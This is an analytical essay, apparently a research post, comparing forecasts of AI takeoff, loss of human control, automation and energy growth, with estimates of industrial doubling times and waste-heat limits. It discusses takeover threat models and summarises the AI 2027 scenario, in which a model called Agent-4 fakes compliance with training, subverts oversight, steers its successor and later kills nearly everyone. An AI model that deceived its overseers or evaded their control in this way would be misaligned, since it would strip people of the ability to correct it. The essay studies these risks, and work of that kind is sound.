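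For each watt of average supply, the panel takes 0.15 MJ to make, the storage 0.17 MJ, and the power lines and other electrical equipment 0.57 MJ, for a total of about 0.90 MJ. One watt provides 0.0864 MJ a day, so the whole system produces as much energy as it took to make in 0.90 ÷ 0.0864, or about 10.4 days.

On its own, this would allow a doubling in about a week. But the factories that make the system also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to repay that energy. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's estimate for the factories gives

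g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is about 0.054, which means a doubling every 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build the factories lengthens this to 16 days.

| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, including factories and build times |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, in daylight only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
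| Power sent 1,000 km, in daylight only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The result doesn't depend much on unusually light factories. With factories like today's, the 13 days would become 32.

Some of the technology is still unproven at this scale. Nobody mass-produces these perovskite cells. The battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at about 100 terawatts (TW), five times the world's present energy use of roughly 20 TW. However, seawater contains far more iodine, and other designs might avoid cesium.

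Even if all of this worked, the economy as a whole could take far longer to double than the 16 days that energy limits allow. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because they have much longer supply chains. An advanced chip now takes about 90 days to go through a factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, demand for chips would grow about 50-fold over those 90 days. Even if AI cut production to 30 days, demand would nearly quadruple before each chip was finished.

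### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of physical production into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note.

| Stage | What changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | AI watches workers through cameras and tells them what to do | A one-time gain of about tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | Machines build more machines without human labor | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
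| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines build things on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

They base the one-year doubling partly on American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI could halve. They also consider a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but making more robots would also require building factories, so they settle on about a year. Elsewhere in the note they say the first doublings might take a few years.

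They then expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. Experience in other industries suggests that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. All nine would take a little over five years, instead of the nine years they would take at a constant growth rate.

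But doubling the number of robots doesn't double energy use. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a humanoid robot could run on 100 watts, like a human body, and that about 100,000 such robots exist. The robots themselves would use as much energy as the world does today after about 21 doublings. Their factories would use much more, but the early part of a robot boom still might not show up in energy statistics.

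Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start later than the rapid growth of AI capability because physical tasks are harder to automate. These tasks are more varied than AI research, and it costs more to collect data on how people do them.

They also expect it to go more slowly, for two reasons. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI software, whose efficiency doubles at least once a year. The feedback loop is also longer, because a company that trains a powerful AI can immediately run millions of copies, while a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build a million robots.

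These are good reasons to expect energy use to rise after takeoff, but they don't show whether it would rise before people lose control. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. A takeover that needed new factories and weapons might have to wait for some of this growth, but one that relied on existing infrastructure wouldn't.

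### How much these estimates can tell us

The third stage has the weakest support. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physical things with brains can reproduce quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence. They show that fast copying is physically possible, but not how long AI would need to invent a machine that copies itself as fast and can also build a power grid.

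Epoch AI also makes the broader criticism that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. For example, Cotra has written that an AI civilization might, within a year or two, develop nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. This assumes that mainly a lack of skilled workers is holding these technologies back. Epoch would like researchers to choose a technology, specify the number of AI workers and their equipment, and then estimate how long development would take. The only public example it could think of was Binder's, about the solar system.

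Even that example doesn't include a date. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances and asks what they could produce. AI might compress those decades into a few years, but some steps are hard to speed up. For example, engineers may have to leave a catalyst outdoors for a year to find out whether it lasts that long. Epoch defends this kind of analysis with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

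Some economists expect far less growth from AI. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that such an estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 level. Binder assumes AI that can do all the work people do, so both calculations could be correct, each for a different kind of AI. They disagree mainly about whether AI like Binder's will arrive within those ten years. Acemoglu's premise looks weaker after a year of rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, but that test doesn't include physical work.

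An industrial explosion could be possible and still be unlikely, as the commenter on Moorhouse's interview with Binder pointed out. Input-output tables can't provide a probability, but they weaken one common reason for thinking it is tiny, namely that factories can't physically expand that fast. It remains uncertain whether AI will be able to do the work and whether those in charge will want the growth.

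### Whether anyone would want the energy

People would probably want some of this growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would double a little over three times. People wouldn't have to give up consumption to get there. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services it provided to people.

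The reasons for going much further have more to do with power over rivals. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Binder thinks this makes restraint very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build them in a neighboring state. If the United States and China both stopped, they would still have to prevent every other country from starting.

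This argument is strongest once many countries can make the robots and the chips. Early on, a few governments might control enough of the supply chain to enforce a limit, particularly if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other. The argument also depends on there being competitors, since a single country or AI system that had already won could expand slowly without being overtaken.

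How much energy an AI in charge would want depends on its goals. More energy would let it run more computers and build more machines, which would help with a very wide range of aims. An AI that feared rivals would have an extra reason to hurry. But an AI with modest goals and no rivals might have little use for 1,000 times as much energy.

Better efficiency could reduce the need for energy, though probably not by enough to cancel out many doublings. The best iron and aluminum plants already use no more than about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so further improvements could save at most about one doubling. Computing may have more room to improve, but if efficiency makes it cheaper, people or AI systems could use more of it.

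Regulation could have a larger effect because solar power needs so much land. Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square meter on average. Supplying another 20 TW, enough to double today's energy use, would take about 500,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Spain. The next doubling would take another 1 million square kilometers. A government might approve panels in the first few deserts and then face much stronger opposition as they spread to farms and forests.

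### The limit set by waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates when waste heat would make Earth's surface hot enough to boil water, though the heat would seriously endanger people long before then.

A rough calculation shows how many doublings are possible. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the remaining 121,000 TW. Heat radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If H is the extra heat in terawatts and today's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C), then

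new temperature = 288 × (1 + H ÷ 121,000)^(1/4)

| Doublings from today's 20 TW | Energy use | Extra heat, compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 TW | 0.5% | 0.4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 11°C |
| 13 | 163,840 TW | 135% | 69°C |

The surface would reach boiling point between the 13th and 14th doublings. The formula leaves out greenhouse warming and feedbacks such as melting ice, so the real limits might come sooner.

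*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that a planet like Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by around 1% a year. Over that time, energy use would double about 14 times. The same growth would take about 14 years if energy use doubled every year, and less than eight months if it doubled every 16 days.

The table assumes that all the energy is new heat, as it would be from nuclear power or fossil fuels. Solar panels on the ground can add less heat, because Earth would have absorbed some of that sunlight anyway. But if pale sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects only 10%, covering the sand with panels means an extra 25% of the sunlight falling there is absorbed, about as much as a good panel turns into electricity. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet can become uninhabitable on this timescale whether the energy comes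 from its star or from fuels on the planet.

Solar power on land would run out of room at about the same point. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times today's energy use. A thousandfold rise would require other sources, such as nuclear power or panels at sea or in space. Moving industry into space would also keep its waste heat away from Earth.

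People who still controlled AI would have a strong reason to stop at around the eighth doubling, or to move further growth into space. An AI that didn't need a habitable planet might keep going until the heat interfered with its machines. A thousandfold rise in energy use on Earth is therefore much more likely after people lose control than before.

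## Complete sequences in published scenarios and forecasts

Few forecasters have given dates for more than two of the four events, and hardly any have given one for the rise in energy use. Different forecasters' dates for the same event can differ by decades.

### The 2023 dialogue

In *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a median for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's was four years away (about 2027), Cotra's 13 years (about 2036) and Erdil's 40 years (about 2063). They also drew curves for when energy use would reach 1,000 times its 2023 level, but barely discussed them. Erdil said he was generally skeptical of arguments with wild conclusions, particularly one that implied such a rise within 10 or 20 years, and the three agreed to talk about remote jobs instead. They never debated which of the two milestones would come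 first.

Kokotajlo gave a sequence only afterward, in reply to the reader who had asked about the missing four years. His best guess was that AI would first become able to do 99% of remote tasks, then to overpower people, and then to do 99% of all tasks, including physical ones. Actually automating those tasks would come last. He thought overpowering people would probably take a general-purpose agent capable of difficult original research, but not the sophisticated robots that physical work requires.

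He expected the first three steps to happen in the same year, possibly the same month. He added that misaligned AI systems might well wait to kill people until the systems no longer needed them.

Another commenter put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, partly because a medium or large power plant takes five to ten years to build. Someone replied that a million superintelligent systems in charge of an obedient country might design an economy that grows much faster than ours. Even so, Binder's later estimates suggest that Kokotajlo's four years were too short, because the first doubling alone would take about four years.

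### *AI 2027*

The most detailed sequence is probably in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI that becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, better than the best AI researchers by about September, and superintelligent by the end of the year.

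In the summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a model called Agent-4 pretends to comply with its training while it subverts oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. Fewer and fewer people manage the company, OpenBrain, and the AI systems increasingly sideline them. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims. By around the end of 2027, people have lost control but still think they are in charge.

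Robots and industry expand afterward. In 2028, the United States and China set up special zones where AI systems can build factories and robots without the usual permits. By early 2030, this robot economy has outgrown the zones. In mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lose control, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The scenario gives no date for a doubling of energy production, but an economy that has spread factories and solar panels over that much land would presumably have doubled it by 2030. The doubling would then come after loss of control and before extinction, and would take much less time than the four to five years that Binder thinks most plausible.

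### Later corrections and *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* is set in that year because its authors thought it the single most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Its *Timelines Forecast* gives some of their reasoning and relies on METR's time horizons. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. The forecast started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 15 minutes. Lifland's central estimate was that AI would need a horizon of ten years to outdo the best programmers, but his range went down to one month.

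The same team built a new model in December 2025. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, moved its forecast dates earlier again. METR had published a revised, faster trend, and new models were in line with it. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

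Revisions like these move the start of takeoff, and everything after it, without changing the order.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also describe the plan as a proposal in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Without the delay, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, so that is the date to compare with other forecasts. In the plan, robots expand industry quickly during the delay, which supplies more computing power for later AI. Governments could therefore change the order of events by delaying superintelligence until after much of the physical automation.

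One reader doubted that robots would be reliable enough to build power plants, mines and chip factories on this schedule. An author replied that companies close to fully automating AI research are probably also close to having such robots. Another reader, who had spent a lot of time in factories, was unconvinced. He wrote that folding sheet metal sounds simple but is brutally hard for a machine to learn, and that even factories that could build themselves would take years to get running. Even if automated research and capable robots arrive close together, companies would still need time to make millions of robots and install them.

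### More recent dates

Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post applies her three stages to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She estimates that adequacy in research will come in about 2028, parity in about 2030 and supremacy in about 2031. She expects supremacy so soon after parity because she thinks parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a self-sufficient AI population plausible within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. She says takeover would be trivial once AI has supremacy in production, a stage that comes much later than the point at which Kokotajlo thinks AI could first overpower people. The two claims are compatible because a takeover can be possible long before it is trivial.

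She has also sometimes underestimated the speed of AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to do that year, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her prediction already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

In his August 2026 interview with Patel, Greenblatt gave medians of about 2030 to 2031 for full automation of AI research and about 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. He raised it partly because better software around the models had made them more useful on very large tasks than he expected.

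Erdil's dates have moved much less. In a comment from about early 2025 on *AI Timelines*, he wrote that he now expected remote jobs to be automated in 30 years instead of 40, or around 2055. In his view, AI had improved at reasoning and earned money faster than he expected, but its ability to stay coherent on long tasks and act independently was roughly on trend.

His shorter-range forecasts have been far too slow. In 2023 he expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion by May 2026. These misses don't refute his 2055 date for remote work, since a company can earn a lot from AI that still can't run a business, but that date looks late now that the best model can complete 41% of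 the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Lee is even more skeptical, at least about physical work. In his debate with Cotra, he gave a median estimate of 50 years until self-sufficient AI, or about 2076.

Two other sequences put more automation before takeoff or loss of control. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a "1% AI economy" from 2028 to 2030 and a "10% AI economy" from 2030 to 2032, with unemployment at 7% to 8% and robots doing several basic physical jobs. AI would noticeably affect employment figures before takeoff, though humans would still do most of the work.

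In a scenario Matthew Barnett sketched in 2023, AI and robots go from producing 10% of GDP to nearly all of it over one to ten years. People then retire because their labor is worth little, and they hand real power to AI while keeping their official titles.

### The sequences side by side

"Undated" in this table means that the forecaster gave no date for the event, even if they discussed it.

| Forecast | Fast takeoff | Loss of control | Near-full automation | Energy rise |
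|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | Implied around 2027 | AI able to overpower people around 2027 | Remote and physical work automatable around 2027; actual automation later, undated | 1,000 times by around 2031 |
| Cotra, 2023 | Undated | Undated | Remote work automatable in 2036 | Rough curve only |
| Erdil, 2023 and 2025 | Undated | Undated | Remote work automatable in 2063, later about 2055 | Rough curve only |
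| Barnett, 2023 | Undated | After people retire | Takes 1 to 10 years from 10% of GDP | Undated |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | March to December 2027 | Around the end of 2027; extinction in mid-2030 | Robots expand from 2028; no date for 99% | Undated, but apparently by 2030 |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI research parity about 2030, supremacy about 2031 | Undated; takeover trivial by production supremacy | Self-sufficient AI plausible by 2031 to 2036 | Undated |
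| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI research automated in 2030 or 2031 | Undated; takeover plausible fairly soon after that | AI beats all humans on the job in 2033 | Undated |
| Lee, 2026 | Undated | Undated | Self-sufficient AI about 2076 | Undated |

Dates are safer to compare within a row than within a column, because forecasters use different definitions. Even within a row, most of the dates are medians, and the difference between two medians can be far from the expected gap.

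Only *AI 2027* gives a date for the loss of control, and it does so as part of a story. Forecasters may avoid giving one because the date depends on AI systems' goals and how people respond, as well as on what AI can do.

### Three quantities behind the disagreements

Forecasters disagree about when takeoff will begin, but a different start date shifts all the later events without changing their order. They disagree about the order mostly because they differ on how long takeoff lasts, how long people take to put new AI to use, and how capable AI must be to overpower people.

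An exercise in *AI Timelines* illustrates the first disagreement. Kokotajlo described six steps toward superintelligence in 2026, and all three forecasters said how likely they would consider artificial general intelligence by 2027 after each step.

| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Step 4: AI assistants roughly double researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
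| Step 5: AI does basically all the research by itself | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo thought a doubling of productivity would nearly settle the question. Erdil thought AI could double productivity and still lack abilities that might take decades to develop. His estimate jumped to 95% at the fifth step because he took that step to mean AI that could do nearly all the work of running an AI company. He said his estimate would be far lower if AI could automate only the company's research.

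Cotra's view was between theirs. She compared the first AI able to replace OpenAI's engineers to a grizzly bear, which has excellent instincts for catching salmon because evolution prepared it for that task. Such an AI might be superb at coding but unable to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly. She still expected it to speed up research, but with many small delays while people worked around its weaknesses.

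Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how quickly people would adopt new AI. Cotra asked Erdil about perfect digital copies of a productive human, without the strange weaknesses of today's AI. He thought these would eventually transform the economy, but only after a few years, perhaps as long as a decade. Kokotajlo expected much of the work of deploying AI to become automatable at around the same time as an AI engineer's work.

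The last disagreement is about takeover. Kokotajlo asked Erdil what would happen if an AI company in 2030 deliberately built a misaligned, power-seeking AI and secretly put it in charge. Erdil answered that nothing notable would happen, because he didn't believe AI would be capable enough by then to manage such a company. Kokotajlo thought AI could overpower people almost as soon as it could do remote work, so the two would have disagreed about the danger even if they had agreed about what AI could do for its customers.

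### A one-year and a ten-year takeoff

Two invented timelines show how much these quantities matter. Both start in year 0, when AI has automated AI research. AI can do half of remote work midway through takeoff and nearly all of it by the end. Companies take three years to put each ability to use. Robots able to do the physical work arrive one year after takeoff ends, and energy production first doubles four to five years after that, as Binder's estimates suggest.

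| Event | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI has automated AI research | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| AI could overpower people, if it needs only the abilities it has a quarter of the way through takeoff | Year 0.25 | Year 2.5 |
| AI could overpower people, if it needs the abilities it has at the end of takeoff | Year 1 | Year 10 |
| AI does half of remote work | Year 3.5 | Year 8 |
| AI does nearly all remote work | Year 4 | Year 13 |
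| AI and robots could do nearly all work, including physical work | Year 2 | Year 11 |
| Energy production has doubled | Years 6 to 7 | Years 15 to 16 |

In both timelines, AI can overpower people before it actually does nearly all remote work, before robots can do nearly all physical work, and before energy production doubles. This is true whether overpowering people is fairly easy or takes the full abilities AI has at the end of takeoff. Energy production doubles last in both, at least five years after AI could overpower people.

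People would see mass automation first in only some of the timelines. With a one-year takeoff, AI could overpower people years before it did half of remote work, while with a ten-year takeoff, it might do half of remote work in year 8 and become able to overpower people only in year 10.

A simple inequality covers both cases. Let T be the length of takeoff, D the deployment lag and c the fraction of takeoff that must pass before AI could overpower people. AI could overpower people in year cT, and it does half of remote work in year T/2 + D. Automation therefore comes first if

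(c − 1/2) × T > D

If AI could overpower people a quarter of the way through takeoff, the left side is negative, so automation on this scale cannot come first. If AI could do so only at the end of takeoff and the deployment lag is three years, takeoff has to last more than six years for automation to come first. Davidson's probabilities in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* imply a 20% to 50% chance of a takeoff that long, but he starts counting before the year 0 used here, which makes his takeoffs longer.

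A long deployment lag makes it harder for automation to come first. With a ten-year lag, the top of Erdil's range, takeoff would have to last more than 20 years for that to happen. His view is consistent with automation coming first only if he also expects a very slow takeoff, which he apparently does.

Some of the orders that hold in both timelines are less certain than they seem. A ten-year takeoff might allow enough time to develop good robots before it ended, in which case AI could do nearly all physical work before it could overpower people. Energy production might also double earlier. It would only have to grow by about 7% a year to double in ten years, and AI could conceivably cause that growth by helping people build power stations.

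AI might also need its own factories and weapons to overpower people. If it had to reach Cotra's stage of supremacy in production first, energy production could double before AI was able to take over, even after a fast takeoff.

### Shared authors and evidence

Several of these forecasts agree that AI will automate research around 2030, but they are far from independent. Kokotajlo took part in the 2023 dialogue and helped write both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists his co-authors as Larsen, Dean, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Greenblatt, so Greenblatt's medians are not an outside check on that scenario. Greenblatt and Larsen are also named on *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on automating AI research.

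The forecasters also influence each other. Greenblatt reviewed *AI Timelines* around the start of 2025 and wrote that he had moved toward Kokotajlo's views. He placed himself about halfway, by geometric mean, between Kokotajlo and Cotra's 2023 position. Their medians were 4 and 13 years, so his would be about 7.2 years, or early 2031 if he was counting from the dialogue.

Cotra replied that her timelines had shortened substantially and were now similar to Greenblatt's. She said she deferred heavily to him and to engineers at METR and Redwood, because they understood the arguments and had more practical experience with AI. Deferring to them is sensible, but it means her forecast provides less additional evidence for his than it seems to.

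Their evidence overlaps too. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, and Cotra now works at METR. Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their 2023 forecasts on models of how much computing power AI would need, including Davidson's. Even Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of it, he would have agreed with Cotra about remote work. Much of their disagreement came from his doubts about the model, which were mostly general doubts about what it might have missed.

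If the errors of four forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging them is only about as good as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts (4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8)). Nobody has measured the real correlation. But if success on METR's software tasks is a poor guide to when AI can automate research, the dates from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt would probably all be too early.
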